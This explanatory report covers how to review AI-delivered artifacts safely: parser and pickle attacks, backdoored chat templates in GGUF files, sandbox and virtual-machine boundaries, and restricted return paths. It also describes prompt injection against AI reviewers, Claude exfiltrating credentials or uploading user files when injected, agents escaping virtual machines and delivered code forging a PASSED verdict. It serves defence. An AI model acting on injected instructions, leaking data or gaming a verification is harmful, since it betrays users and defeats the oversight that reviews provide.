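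A word of *s* bytes with *k* references at each of *n* levels expands to *s* × *k*ⁿ bytes. With ten references per level, each extra level adds one short line to the file but multiplies the result by ten, so a file of less than a kilobyte can fill a computer's memory. Programmers call this the "billion laughs" attack.

Heimes and Brandl describe a variant that works even if the parser forbids deep nesting. The file defines one long entity and refers to it repeatedly. If the entity has 3,000 characters and the file refers to it 100,000 times, using three characters for each reference, the parser expands about 303,000 characters to 300 million.

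According to the current documentation, Expat versions before 2.7.2 may be vulnerable to both attacks. The earlier edition listed 2.4.1 as the first safe version, so a machine that met the old requirement may need an update. Some Python installations use the operating system's copy of Expat, and updating Python won't update that copy. The value `pyexpat.EXPAT_VERSION` shows which version is in use.

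### NumPy arrays

An ordinary NumPy array holds only numbers, but an object array can hold any Python object. NumPy saves object arrays with pickle, so loading one from a file can run code.

NumPy stopped loading pickled object arrays by default in version 1.16.3, in response to a vulnerability registered in 2019. The `load` function now raises an error when it finds an object array, unless the programmer sets `allow_pickle=True`. According to NumPy's manual, this setting also removes the limit on header size, because a user who allows pickles has by definition decided to trust the file. The limit exists because of weaknesses in `literal_eval`.

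Setting `allow_pickle=True` in NumPy makes the error go away by turning off the protection, as disabling PyTorch's restricted loader does. A reviewer who finds this setting in a delivered script should therefore ask why the data needs it. A table of measurements can almost always be saved as ordinary arrays, with text in a separate file.

### Chat templates

Before a language model receives a conversation, a program joins the messages into one text, with markers that show who wrote each one. The instructions for doing this are called a chat template. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) explains that most chat templates are small programs in Jinja2, a text-generation language with conditions and loops. They run every time someone uses the model.

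GGUF, a popular format for compressed language models, stores the template in the same file as the weights. A GGUF file therefore normally contains a program as well as numbers, which a reviewer might not expect. In April 2026, Hugging Face had more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories.

The software that runs the template determines what it can do. Jinja2's ordinary environment doesn't isolate templates from Python. SGLang, a server for language models, used this environment in its document-ranking feature, so a malicious template could run Python code on the server, according to CERT/CC. The code ran only when a request reached that feature, so a reviewer could have loaded the model and chatted with it without seeing anything unusual.

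CERT/CC published its advisory on April 20, 2026, having received no response or patch from the developers. It recommended `ImmutableSandboxedEnvironment`, a Jinja2 mode that restricts what templates can reach, as The Hacker News (2026) reports. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists only versions before 0.5.11 as affected, which suggests that the developers have since fixed the flaw. The Hacker News also mentions a similar flaw from 2024 in llama_cpp_python, another package for running models, and a related one that vLLM fixed in late 2025.

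Jinja2's restricted mode runs inside the Python process, as PyTorch's restricted loader does, and can have its own flaws. Fedora's guide warns that sandboxing untrusted Python code inside Python doesn't work reliably. The mode is still worth using because templates are much more limited than Python code, but the model server should also run inside an outer sandbox.

A template formats the text that the model receives, so no sandbox can prevent it from changing that text. Fogel and colleagues showed that an altered template can add hidden instructions under certain conditions. In their tests on 18 models, average factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when those conditions applied and showed no measurable change otherwise. Hugging Face's automated scans flagged none of the altered files.

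Tests of the model may therefore miss the problem, and checking the weights certainly will. The most useful check is to compare the template with the one the model's original developer published. The 1.8 million files contained only 3,130 different templates, so a template that matches no known one deserves a careful reading.

### Memory errors in parsers

Even a file whose format contains nothing to evaluate can lead to code execution. Many parsers are written in C or C++, which leave the programmer to check that data fits in the memory allocated for it.

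Suppose a parser multiplies two numbers from a file to calculate how many bytes it needs, and stores the answer in a field that holds at most 65,535. An answer of 70,000 doesn't fit, so the field wraps around to zero like a car's odometer and ends up at 4,464. The parser reserves 4,464 bytes and then copies 70,000 bytes into that space. The extra bytes overwrite whatever comes next in memory. If that includes information about which code to run next, whoever created the file may be able to take control of the program.

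The same mistake occurs in real parsers, which use larger fields. The GGUF parser in llama.cpp, a widely used C++ program for running language models, had this flaw. NVD's *CVE-2026-27940 Detail*, published on March 12, 2026, describes a calculation that overflowed and made the program reserve too little memory. The program then wrote at least 528 bytes of the file author's data past the end of that memory. Build b8146 fixed the flaw.

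The developers had fixed a similar mistake in the same source file in July 2025. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) rates that mistake 8.9 out of 10 for severity. According to NVD, the fix "overlooked some areas". The NVD entry doesn't state whether the 2026 flaw could allow code execution, but Red Hat's *CVE-2026-33298* states that another overflow in llama.cpp's handling of GGUF files could.

GGUF files therefore carry both risks. Rendering the template in Jinja2's restricted mode would not have prevented these overflows, because they came from the sizes given in the file. A reviewer who used an old version of llama.cpp just to extract the template would have run the faulty parser before reading any of the template.

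### Which remedy addresses which problem

| Remedy | Evaluation of the file's contents | Memory errors |
|---|---|---|
| A simpler format | Prevents it if the format has nothing to evaluate | Makes them less likely |
| A literal-only parser | Prevents it | Little effect |
| A parser in a memory-safe language | No effect | Prevents most of them |
| Running the parser inside a sandbox | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |

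Of these measures, only a simpler format helps prevent both problems, and a reviewer can often insist on one. Settings can usually be stored as JSON, and weights as Safetensors. But simple formats can't represent some data, as PyYAML's maintainers found when they considered making the safe loader the default.

Literal-only parsers suit files that must stay in a richer format. But they can still have bugs, and `literal_eval` can crash on text that contains only literals.

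Memory-safe languages, such as Rust and Python, automatically check that data stays within its own memory, but these checks don't stop a parser from evaluating a file's contents as code. PyYAML's original loader, which is written in Python, would call any function a file named. A reviewer also can't assume that a Python program is free of memory errors, because many Python libraries, including NumPy and the XML modules, use C code for demanding work. Fedora gives the same warning about ctypes, the standard Python module for calling C code.

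A sandbox doesn't prevent either problem, but it makes richer formats easier to accept. A reviewer can read a YAML file with `SafeLoader` inside the sandbox, write the values out as JSON, and let only the JSON leave. The program outside should limit the file's size and check that every value has the expected type, because an attacker who has taken over the parser can write anything into the output.

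## Sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

Most advice about opening untrusted files recommends a sandbox. Sandboxes vary widely in strength, from a few restrictions on a single program to a separate computer, and a careless setting can make even a strong one useless.

If inspecting an artifact may run its author's code, the boundary has to limit what that code can do. The code should be able to read only the artifact and the tools that check it, and change only files that the reviewer will throw away. It should be able to contact only what the review needs. Nothing the code started or wrote should remain to affect the next review.

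*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) separates protecting the host, the computer that runs the sandbox, from protecting the data inside the sandbox. If a reviewer puts confidential test data in a sandbox and leaves the network on, the artifact's code could send that data to a stranger without compromising the host.

### What each boundary shares with the host

The kernel is the core of an operating system. A program can't open a file or use the network by itself, so it makes a system call to have the kernel do it. The kinds of sandbox differ mainly in which kernel handles these calls.

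| Boundary | What it shares with the host | What failure would breach it |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules on one process | The kernel, and everything the rules leave open | A flaw in the kernel, or a missing rule |
| Container | The kernel | A flaw in the kernel or in the container software |
| Container with gVisor | The kernel, but mostly through gVisor | A flaw in gVisor, usually together with one in the host's kernel |
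| Virtual machine | The hardware and the hypervisor | A flaw in the hypervisor or in a device it simulates |
| Separate physical machine | The network, and any drives that carry files across | A flaw in something the machine can reach, or in software that reads the returned files |

Researchers have published breaches of each kind, and developers have issued fixes.

### Rules on a single process

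*Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) describes a Linux feature that lets a program restrict itself. The program lists the folders and network ports it will need, and the kernel limits it to those. This requires no administrator rights. The program can add restrictions later but can't remove any, and every program it starts inherits them. A review script can therefore restrict itself just before it opens an artifact.

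Landlock's network rules apply to ports, the numbered channels that separate kinds of traffic. They can permit web traffic in general but can't limit it to one website.

A second Linux feature, seccomp, limits which system calls a program may make. The Linux kernel documentation page *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* warns that this filtering "isn't a sandbox". The filtering reduces how much of the kernel a program can reach, but developers have to combine it with other restrictions.

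*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) uses Landlock and seccomp to enforce fixed rules, and a supervising program to make decisions such as which servers the code may contact. It added about 5 milliseconds to a program's startup time. A database ran as fast under Sandlock as without it, but at only about 76% of that speed under Docker, the best-known container software.

Sandlock passed all ten of Wang and Zheng's simple tests of whether it blocked or allowed what its rules specified. None of these tests was an attempt to break out of the sandbox. Wang and Zheng assume that the host's kernel has no flaws an attacker can use, and they recommend small virtual machines for hostile code on systems that several customers share.

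The available restrictions also depend on the kernel's version. Salaün's example program skips any restriction that an older kernel doesn't support and runs anyway, which gives ordinary users as much protection as their system allows. Sandlock won't start on a kernel older than Linux 6.12. Sandlock's approach is safer for a reviewer, who might otherwise open a hostile file with some restrictions missing.

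### Containers

A container gives a group of processes its own view of the computer, with separate files, process lists and network connections. It usually starts from an image, a prepared copy of a small Linux system, so a reviewer can delete the container and start again from the same state. But the processes still send system calls to the host's kernel. According to *Tracekit Box* (2026), a paper on running AI agents in small virtual machines, a kernel bug that affects one container therefore affects all of them.

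The boundary between a container and the reviewer's machine depends on the operating system and the type of container. Windows offers two types, and raesene (2022) quotes Microsoft's statement that only the type with a hypervisor is a security boundary. On a Mac, Docker runs its containers inside a Linux virtual machine, as Prasakis notes, so they share that machine's kernel rather than the Mac's. On a Linux laptop, the same Docker command gives code direct access to the laptop's kernel.

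### gVisor

gVisor puts a second kernel between a container and the host. This kernel runs as an ordinary program, intercepts the container's system calls and handles most of them itself. Code in the container therefore deals with much less of the host's kernel.

According to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, calculations run at full speed because they go straight to the processor. System calls, network traffic and file operations are slower because they pass through extra software. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes AI agents at work in healthcare, reports that in one deployment each new network connection took 2 to 5 milliseconds longer, and reading files from start to finish had about 20% to 40% overhead. A reviewer would probably notice little difference when running a long model evaluation, but installing a project with thousands of small files could take noticeably longer.

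Models often need a graphics processor (GPU). gVisor supports GPUs by passing requests to the host's drivers, according to gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents*. This keeps the model fast but exposes those drivers to code inside the sandbox.

### Virtual machines

A virtual machine has its own kernel. Code that takes over this kernel controls only the virtual machine, and it must exploit another flaw, in the hypervisor or a simulated device, to reach the host.

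Virtual machines used to be too slow and heavy for short jobs. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes the traditional choice between virtual machines, with strong security and high overhead, and containers, with weaker security and little overhead. Amazon built Firecracker to avoid that choice by running very small virtual machines. By 2020 it was handling trillions of requests a month.

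According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, Firecracker simulates only a network card, a disk and a one-button keyboard for resetting the machine. Having fewer devices leaves less code for an attacker to probe and less to start up. AWS gives a start-up time of under 125 milliseconds on one type of server. In the same description, AWS says Firecracker does not support GPUs or other AI accelerators, so a reviewer who needs one would need to check whether the current version supports it or use a larger virtual machine.

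A separate kernel is no longer enough to contain the strongest attackers. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Trail of Bits, 2026), as quoted in Schneier's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026), concludes that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a modern AI agent with strong hacking skills. A delivered file is usually easier to contain than a live agent because, if the network is off, no model is running in the sandbox to try another attack when the first fails. Running the AI system in the same virtual machine as the files it produced removes this advantage.

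### A separate physical machine

For untrusted programs, researchers at ivision prefer a separate kernel "or better yet" entirely separate hardware. A spare computer with no network connection shares no kernel, hypervisor or processor with the reviewer's machine, so a flaw in any of those would expose only the spare.

The main drawbacks of using a separate physical computer are the extra hardware and labour. Someone has to carry files to the machine and restore it after each review, which takes much longer than deleting a virtual machine. Reinstalling the operating system may not be enough to restore it, because code with full control of a computer can sometimes alter its firmware, the low-level software stored on its chips.

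### Start-up times

Published start-up times depend on what each paper measures. Wang and Zheng list approximate figures for several tools. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), a paper about the isolation product Edera, counts the full time until a container is running, including the time to start any virtual machine around it.

| Tool | Kind of boundary | Wang and Zheng | *Goldilocks Isolation* |
|---|---|---|---|
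| Sandlock | Rules on a process | 6 ms | Not tested |
| Docker | Container | 300 ms | 570 ms |
| gVisor | Container with its own kernel | 200 ms | 680 ms |
| Firecracker | Small virtual machine | 100 ms | 2,422 ms |
| Kata Containers | Container inside a small virtual machine | Not listed | 1,913 ms |

Firecracker is faster than Docker in one column and takes four times as long in the other. The first figure is close to AWS's time for starting the virtual machine alone. The second is more useful to a reviewer, who can't inspect anything until the tools inside are running. Both papers compare other people's tools with the authors' own, so small differences warrant caution.

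These delays don't matter to a person who spends an hour on one delivery, but they matter more to an automated check. Opening 10,000 files one after another, each in its own sandbox, would add one minute of start-up time at 6 milliseconds per sandbox and 6.7 hours at 2.4 seconds. A reasonable compromise is one virtual machine for each delivery, with process rules inside it for each file.

### Why the settings matter more

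NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, published in January 2026, lists three mandatory controls for coding agents. They block network connections to unapproved destinations, writes outside the project folder, and changes to configuration files anywhere. The guidance recommends a separate kernel but does not require one.

That order makes sense because an attacker must find a flaw to break through a boundary, but needs only ordinary commands to use what the boundary permits. NVIDIA's guidance covers agents while they work and leaves the user to deal with harmful output. Here the reviewer is that user, and the same controls suit delivered code.

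Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* similarly reports that hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp had been dependable, and that the flaws were in software the company had built around them. This is one company's account of its own products, and the Trail of Bits finding is a reason not to rely on standard components alone. But a reviewer who connects several tools with a homemade script should suspect the script before the tools.

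If the host and the sandbox can both write to a folder, code in the sandbox can use it to affect the host later. For example, the code can change the project's Git hooks or editor settings, which may run when someone opens the folder on the host. NVIDIA therefore wants agents to be unable to change such files, even if the user approves the change.

Anthropic's desktop product Cowork runs code in a virtual machine and offers three ways to share a folder: read-only, read and write, or read and write without deleting. Read-only is enough for most inspection. The reviewer can share a read-only copy of the artifact and add an empty, writable folder for results. The reviewer then needs to check anything in the results folder before it leaves that folder.

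Inconvenience can lead people to skip or loosen such limits. In Prasakis's survey, fewer than 40% of the 68 people who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox, and sharing files was one of the difficulties they reported. The survey was informal and relied on Prasakis's own contacts, so the percentage is a rough indication. Someone who finds file sharing awkward may share a whole home folder, including any passwords stored in it.

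Most reviews need no passwords or access keys, so the sandbox should start without any. NVIDIA recommends adding only those a task requires, preferably as short-lived tokens.

Tracekit Box goes further by keeping the real credential out of its virtual machine. The machine holds only a placeholder, which a program on the host replaces with the real credential when a request goes to an approved server. The program also removes the credential from the replies. Code inside the machine can't steal the credential because it never receives it, but it may still be able to use it by sending requests through that program. In guidance released in May, CISA (2026) and five partner agencies call this pattern a "confused deputy", in which a trusted component misuses its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. The credential should therefore carry very few permissions.

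An AI reviewer's judgement can't replace these limits. In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that included sending credentials to an outside server. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network connections would have prevented this.

The simplest option is to turn off network access. If a project has to download its dependencies, the reviewer can split the work into two stages, as Wang and Zheng suggest for agents. The first stage installs the dependencies with access to the package registry but no private data, and the second runs the tests with the data but no network. Installation code can still leave something harmful in the files passed to the test stage, so that stage needs its own limits.

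Approving a server for network access means approving everything it lets people do. Cowork's virtual machine had to contact Anthropic's servers to work. Those servers also accept file uploads, and an outside researcher showed that a malicious document could lead Claude to upload a user's files to someone else's account while connecting only to approved addresses. Anthropic fixed this by letting through only requests that carry the session's own token, and it now describes each approved address as a "capability grant". A reviewer who permits a code-hosting site should likewise ask whether code in the sandbox could publish something there.

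Background services on the host that accept requests from other programs are easy to overlook. One is Docker's own service, which normally runs with administrator rights, so a container that can send it commands has much the same power over the host. Another is a Jupyter server running outside the sandbox.

Anthropic moved some of Cowork's helper programs, which connect Claude to other software, out of the virtual machine. They had been hard to audit there, and some needed databases on the host. The company treats them as software the user has chosen to install. This is reasonable for an office assistant, but a review of untrusted files rarely needs such helpers, and each one is another program that code inside the virtual machine can send requests to.

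A reused sandbox accumulates files, credentials and running programs, and a file reviewed earlier can tamper with the review of a later one. NVIDIA recommends either creating a new sandbox for each task or regularly rebuilding it from a known state. For untrusted files, a new sandbox each time is better.

The reviewer's records should survive, however. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise isolating agents where they can't write to logs, and the same applies to delivered code. Keeping records takes some planning with a virtual machine, because security software on the host can't monitor activity inside it. Companies that evaluated Cowork raised this problem. Anthropic's answer is to export event logs for administrators to read afterwards, which doesn't provide live monitoring.

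### Forbid-lists and permit-lists

A sandbox's rules, like the scanners' lists of function names, can either forbid what is listed or permit only what is listed. If a reviewer forbids code to read the folder that holds login keys, the rule doesn't protect keys that a new program stores in a different folder. A rule that permits reading only the artifact's folder protects both places, even if the reviewer doesn't know that either exists.

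A permit-list restricts only the kinds of action it is set up to control. A program that uses Landlock first declares which kinds the kernel should control, such as writing files or making TCP connections, and the kernel blocks everything of those kinds that no rule allows. Any kind the program leaves out stays unrestricted. Landlock gained rules for UDP, another common network protocol, well after those for TCP. A sandbox written before the UDP rules existed may block every TCP connection but leave UDP open until someone updates it.

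ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that incomplete or outdated permit-lists may give agents more access than intended. They recommend approved lists of tools as well as outright bans.

NVIDIA combines the two in four levels, which adapt easily to a review:

| NVIDIA's level | How a reviewer could apply it |
|---|---|
| Bans that no user can override | The reviewer's passwords, keys and startup files |
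| Free use of the project folder, except configuration files | A disposable copy of the artifact |
| Named exceptions for particular tasks | The package registry, during installation only |
| Everything else blocked unless the user approves it each time | Refuse the action and record it |

The last level blocks everything by default, but people can approve exceptions, so the bans in the first level are still needed. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users accepted about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention as the requests multiplied. Requests fell by 84% after Anthropic added a sandbox that let the agent work freely within fixed limits. NVIDIA advises against reusing an approval, since one legitimate exception could let a later attack through.

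A permit-list that lets harmless programs run may take less effort to write than reviewers expect. Wang and Zheng ran Python, Node and two common build and test tools unmodified under Sandlock, mainly by permitting access to the programs' temporary folders. A reviewer can work out such a list once, using a trusted project, and apply it to every delivery of the same type. If an artifact then tries to use something outside the list, the reviewer should find out why before permitting it.

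## Comparing review setups on one delivery

Suppose an AI system has trained a model to sort product photographs into ten categories and reports 91% accuracy. The system delivers a folder containing a PyTorch checkpoint, a Python source package, a notebook with stored outputs, a YAML settings file and a .git subfolder. The folder is a copy rather than a clone, so the Git data includes settings and hooks. A reviewer has to decide whether the company can use the model.

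### The reviewer's own workstation

The most convenient approach is to open the folder in the usual editor, accept the trust prompt and inspect the files with the usual tools. All five parts can then run code: the Git data when the editor checks for changes, the package during installation, the notebook when the reviewer runs its cells, and the checkpoint and YAML file if the reviewer uses unrestricted loaders. This code can read the reviewer's keys and email, contact the company's internal servers and change the test results.

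Each part has its own safeguard, such as PyTorch's restricted loader or PyYAML's `SafeLoader`, but the reviewer needs all five to work. If each safeguard worked in 95% of reviews and failures were independent, all five would work in 77%. These figures are invented, but the risks add up in the same way for any delivery that mixes file types.

A plain-text viewer on the same workstation avoids most of the danger. The reviewer can read the package's source, the YAML file, and Git's settings and hooks. The notebook's code is readable too, although its stored charts appear as long runs of letters and digits. Most of the checkpoint is binary numbers, and Git compresses its history, so neither is readable. The reviewer also can't check this way whether the model is right 91% of the time.

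Other programs on the workstation may open the files automatically. A file manager has to parse a picture to draw its thumbnail, and the security blog The Invisible Things (2013) advises turning thumbnails off. The viewer can also have flaws. Dangerzone's *April is the cruelest month* (2026) describes a flaw in iTerm2, a terminal program for Macs, that could make it act on untrusted text it displays. Dangerzone, a tool for opening suspicious documents, replaces the control characters in such text before printing it.

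### A container that shares the home folder

To test the model, the reviewer has to run code from the delivery. A tempting shortcut is to start a Docker container and share the whole home folder with it, so the tools inside can find everything they need.

Code in the container can then read any keys and passwords in the home folder and send them elsewhere, since Docker containers normally have network access. It can also change the reviewer's files. According to Docker's *Bind mounts*, a shared folder is writable by default, and changes to it may affect host programs unrelated to Docker. On a Mac, Docker runs containers in a virtual machine and passes the shared folder through to them.

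A read-only option prevents the changes but not the theft of keys. According to Docker, a container on Docker Desktop can reach only the host files that someone has shared with it. The reviewer could therefore share only the delivery's folder, make it read-only, and turn off the network.

With the home folder shared, the code can do harm without breaking out of the container. The container's boundary effectively fails if ordinary tools outside it later act on files from inside, and here those files include every project and startup script in the home folder. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Pillar Security reported weaknesses of this general kind in four popular coding agents in July 2026.

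### A disposable virtual machine

A disposable virtual machine with no network and no credentials is much safer. The reviewer copies in the delivery and a set of test photographs, runs whatever the test requires, then deletes the machine. Code from all five parts may still run, but it can reach only the delivery, the review tools and the photographs. Even if the photographs are confidential, the code has no network connection to send them over.

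Some disposable machines lack these limits. Windows Sandbox, which comes with some editions of Windows, deletes its contents when the user closes it. But Microsoft's *Use and configure Windows Sandbox* lists the network connection, microphone and shared clipboard as on by default. Any folder the user shares with the sandbox is also writable by default, and changes to that folder remain after the sandbox closes. The reviewer can change all of these defaults in a short configuration file.

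The remaining weakness is that the reviewer will want to take the test results out of the machine, and perhaps the rerun notebook or the wheel built from the package. Code from the delivery could have altered any of these. Opening the rerun notebook in JupyterLab on the workstation, or installing the wheel there, would bring back much of the original danger.

### The return path

The Invisible Things described this problem when introducing a PDF converter for Qubes OS, an operating system that keeps tasks in separate virtual machines. If a disposable machine converts a suspicious PDF and the user copies the new PDF back, the isolation "gives us nothing", because a compromised converter can return a malicious file. Qubes OS's *How to copy and move files* warns more generally that moving data from a less trusted place to a more trusted one is "always potentially insecure" if software at the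 destination parses it. This is true even if someone carries the data between two computers with no network connection.

Qubes solved this by accepting only data so simple that software could hardly misread it. For each page, the disposable machine sends a width, a height and the colour of every pixel. With one byte each for red, green and blue, a page of 850 by 1,100 pixels takes 850 × 1,100 × 3 = 2,805,000 bytes. The receiving program checks that the dimensions are reasonable and that the number of bytes received matches them exactly.

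The receiving program must also treat the bytes as pixels, whatever they look like. Otherwise ImageMagick, the image software in the Qubes converter, would try to detect the format from the contents and might parse them as a more complicated one. With the format fixed in advance, a compromised converter can normally do no worse than send a misleading picture or a page of coloured noise.

The strictest of the five setups applies this rule to the whole delivery. The virtual machine returns only inert copies, such as text and pixels, and a verdict that must be either PASSED or FAILED. A small program outside the machine checks what arrives and treats anything unexpected as a failure. New Zealand's government security manual, published by the intelligence agency GCSB, has a similar rule for data that passes through a content filter. On systems classified Confidential or higher, agencies must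 block any data that fails validation, and they should do the same on all other systems.

A fixed format makes the verdict safe to read, but the verdict may still be false. If code from the delivery runs in the same virtual machine as the test, it might be able to write PASSED itself. The reviewer can prevent this for the accuracy test by keeping the correct answers outside the machine. Suppose there are 1,000 test photographs, spread evenly over the ten categories. The machine receives the photographs without their categories and returns one digit for each. A program outside checks that there are exactly 1,000 digits and compares them with the correct answers. Guessing would get about 100 right, so a score near 910 is good evidence that the model works, provided the AI system never had access to the answers.

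| Setup | What may run | What it could reach | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal editor on the workstation | Code from all five parts | Everything the reviewer's account can | No separate return, because the code is already on the workstation |
| Plain-text viewer on the workstation | Nothing, apart from flaws in the viewer or other programs that open the files | Nothing by design, or the reviewer's account after a flaw | The reviewer's notes |
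| Container sharing the home folder | Code from all five parts | The home folder and the network | Any file the code has changed in the home folder |
| Disposable virtual machine, no network or credentials | Code from all five parts | The delivery, the review tools and the test data | Any files the reviewer copies out |
| The same machine with a restricted return path | Code from all five parts | The delivery, the review tools and the test data | Inert copies and a verdict in a fixed format |

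The two virtual machine setups differ only in what leaves the virtual machine. This matters most for a team that reviews many deliveries, because every file someone copies out is another chance for code to reach the workstation.

### Inert copies and their cost

Dangerzone, maintained by the nonprofit Freedom of the Press Foundation, is a public example of the pixel method. Journalists use it to open files from strangers. According to its website, it accepts more than 20 file types, including PDFs, office documents and pictures. It converts a document to a PDF inside a sandbox, turns each page into pixels, and builds a new PDF from them. The Eclectic Light Company's *How to open a suspicious document or app* (2026) explains that on a Mac, only the steps up to the pixels take place in the sandbox, and text recognition makes the new PDF searchable.

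Dangerzone's developers assume that a determined attacker will take over the software that opens the document (Métaireau, Pyrgiotis and Perot, *Safe Ride into the Dangerzone*, 2024). They therefore run that software in two nested containers, with gVisor around the inner one. Neither container has a network connection or a shared folder.

In April 2026 researchers disclosed a flaw that let any user take full control of Linux systems dating back to 2017. Dangerzone's developers tried the published exploit in their sandbox, and it failed because gVisor doesn't support the vulnerable feature. One failed exploit is limited evidence, but it supports the decision to put a layer between the document and the Linux kernel.

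An earlier audit by the security company IncludeSec (2024) found three low-risk problems in Dangerzone and seven that posed no immediate risk. The Freedom of the Press Foundation says one of the seven was a possible attack through the text recognition software. Pixels can therefore still carry some risk when software interprets them. The software in the sandbox also needs updates. Dangerzone (2025) added automatic updates for it in version 0.10.0, but users have to turn them on.

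Dangerzone is not designed for any of the five parts of this delivery, but a reviewer's own script could make inert copies of them.

| Part | Inert copy | What the copy may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Weights in Safetensors, and a text list of the functions and classes the original names | Training settings and other stored objects |
| Python package | Source files as plain text | Compiled files |
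| Notebook | Code as text and charts as pixels | Interactive features and cell metadata |
| YAML file | Values as JSON | Comments and tags |
| Git data | History, settings and hooks as plain text | Changes that no branch or tag leads to |

The drawback of this method is that the reviewer sees a copy, not what the company will deploy. GCSB (2025) notes that converting data to another format can destroy "most malicious active content", but that content remains in the original. A reviewer who sees a clean picture of a notebook has learned little about whether the notebook file is safe to open. Reporters Without Borders' *Securely opening suspicious documents with Dangerzone* also points out that conversion changes a file's metadata, so a forensic investigation may need the original.

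A compromised machine can also send a false copy, for example one that omits a line of source code. The reviewer can reduce this risk by making the copies in a fresh virtual machine before running anything from the delivery. The package's source and the YAML file don't need a converter, because the reviewer can read the original bytes in a text viewer.

The company can sometimes avoid the problem by deploying the copy. The reviewer could convert the weights to Safetensors, test the converted file in a new virtual machine and approve that file for use. The settings could stay in JSON. This doesn't work for the package, because the company needs code that runs.

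### Tying the verdict to the original

If the company deploys the original, it needs to know that the verdict applies to exactly the files it has. It can check this with a hash, such as SHA-256.

The reviewer should calculate the hash outside the virtual machine, before opening anything, because code inside the machine could alter the files or report a false hash. Ordinary use can change them too. For example, running the notebook and saving it replaces the stored outputs. The simplest approach is to pack the delivery into one archive as it arrives, hash the archive and send a copy of it into the machine. When the verdict comes back, a program outside can write a record like this:

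```json
{
  "file": "delivery.tar",
  "sha256": "3b1f...",
  "policy": "model-review-4",
  "time": "2026-12-05T10:30:00Z",
  "result": "PASSED"
}
```

Only the last value depends on the virtual machine. The others come from the program outside it, which also signs the record with a key that never enters the machine. Before deployment, another program checks the signature, hashes the archive again and rejects the archive if the two hashes differ.

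SLSA, an industry framework for protecting software from tampering, defines a fuller record of this kind. It includes the file's hash, the verifier's identity, the policy, the time and a result of PASSED or FAILED. People who rely on the record must decide in advance which signing keys they accept for each verifier, because otherwise anyone could issue a pass in someone else's name.

A matching hash proves only that the file hasn't changed since the review, so the hash will still match if the reviewer missed a harmful line. SLSA describes the record as useful to people who trust the verifier.

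The hash also doesn't cover anything outside the archive. If the company later builds the package into a wheel, the wheel is a new file with its own hash, and it may bring in dependencies that nobody reviewed. SLSA's format can record the results for dependencies, but a verifier may omit that field and so make no claim about them.

A hash also doesn't prevent two programs from reading the same file differently. Bratus warns in *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake* that this can happen when a file contains conflicting descriptions of an object's size or content. The reviewer's loader and the company's production server could therefore build different models from the same checkpoint, although using the same loader and version in both places makes this less likely.

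### Language models as reviewers

Converting the delivery to plain text protects a human reviewer's tools, but if the reviewer is a language model, the text itself can still influence the review. A comment in the package, a note in the notebook or a message in the Git history might contain an instruction to approve the delivery.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why prompt injection is hard to prevent. A database can keep commands apart from data, but a language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. He thinks the problem may never be completely fixed. He recommends giving a model that reads someone's text no more privileges than that person has, a rule he takes from an online discussion.

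In this example, the AI reviewer should have no more access than the AI system that wrote the delivery ought to have. It may need to read the files and run tests, but it doesn't need the company's credentials or permission to deploy anything. Its tools should run in the same disposable machine as the code. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) describes prototype tools that run every command from Claude Code, Codex or another agent in a Linux sandbox limited to chosen folders and servers. A model could still misuse any tools it has outside the sandbox.

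A fixed verdict helps if a second AI system acts on the result, since the word PASSED can't contain a new instruction. Anthropic similarly suggests having one agent read untrusted content and return structured facts to another, but warns that the second agent may trust those facts too much because they came from another agent. A reviewer manipulated by the files it inspects can still return PASSED, so an AI reviewer's approval shouldn't be enough on its own for a delivery that could do serious harm.

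### Slower reviews and hidden behaviour

Many developers would object that the strictest setup is too slow and artificial. O’Shei (2026), in *External sandboxes split agent reasoning from execution*, points out that real projects depend on databases and internal services. Their tests fail in a minimal sandbox, which tempts developers to loosen the network rules until little isolation remains. This is one developer's opinion, but a strict policy could plausibly end up weaker than a moderate one in this way.

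Much of the delay comes from preparing the machine, and a team can do that once. It can keep a template with the right version of PyTorch, the test photographs and a small database of invented records, and start each review from a fresh copy. Tests that need a database then pass without any connection to the real one. The template takes more work to build if the project uses dozens of services, and a substitute may not behave exactly like the real service.

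The second part of the objection, that isolation hides behaviour seen only in real use, is harder to answer. The package might contact a server only when it finds a network connection, or fail only with a month's worth of customer data. The model might do well on the test photographs and badly on those that customers send. There seems to be no good measurement of how often isolated reviews miss such behaviour.

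But the reviewer's workstation is also a poor substitute for real use, because its data and users differ from the production server's, and an hour's test there won't reveal a failure that takes a month to appear. Dropping the isolation would expose the reviewer's keys without making the test much more realistic. A better option is to follow the isolated review with a limited trial, in which the model handles a small share of real photographs with few permissions and someone reads the logs. The trial could still do some harm, but the reviewer will already have removed the problems that were visible in isolation.

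Not every file needs the full procedure. In its Claude Code documentation, Anthropic compares several kinds of isolation and advises users to choose one based on the threats they face. The company's engineers also recommend considering whether the user can judge what an agent is about to do. A reviewer who is fluent in Python can learn a lot by reading the package in a text viewer, but one who isn't would learn almost nothing that way and would depend on tests in the virtual machine.

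The Invisible Things blog describes matching the setup to the file. Its author converted short invoices and contracts to pixels, but kept long technical manuals as ordinary PDFs so they could be searched. The manuals stayed in a separate virtual machine that held only public material, so an attacker who took it over would gain nothing confidential. A reader preferred a sacrificial computer for all PDFs, but the author replied that this would be irresponsible for confidential ones, because a malicious PDF could leak the others.

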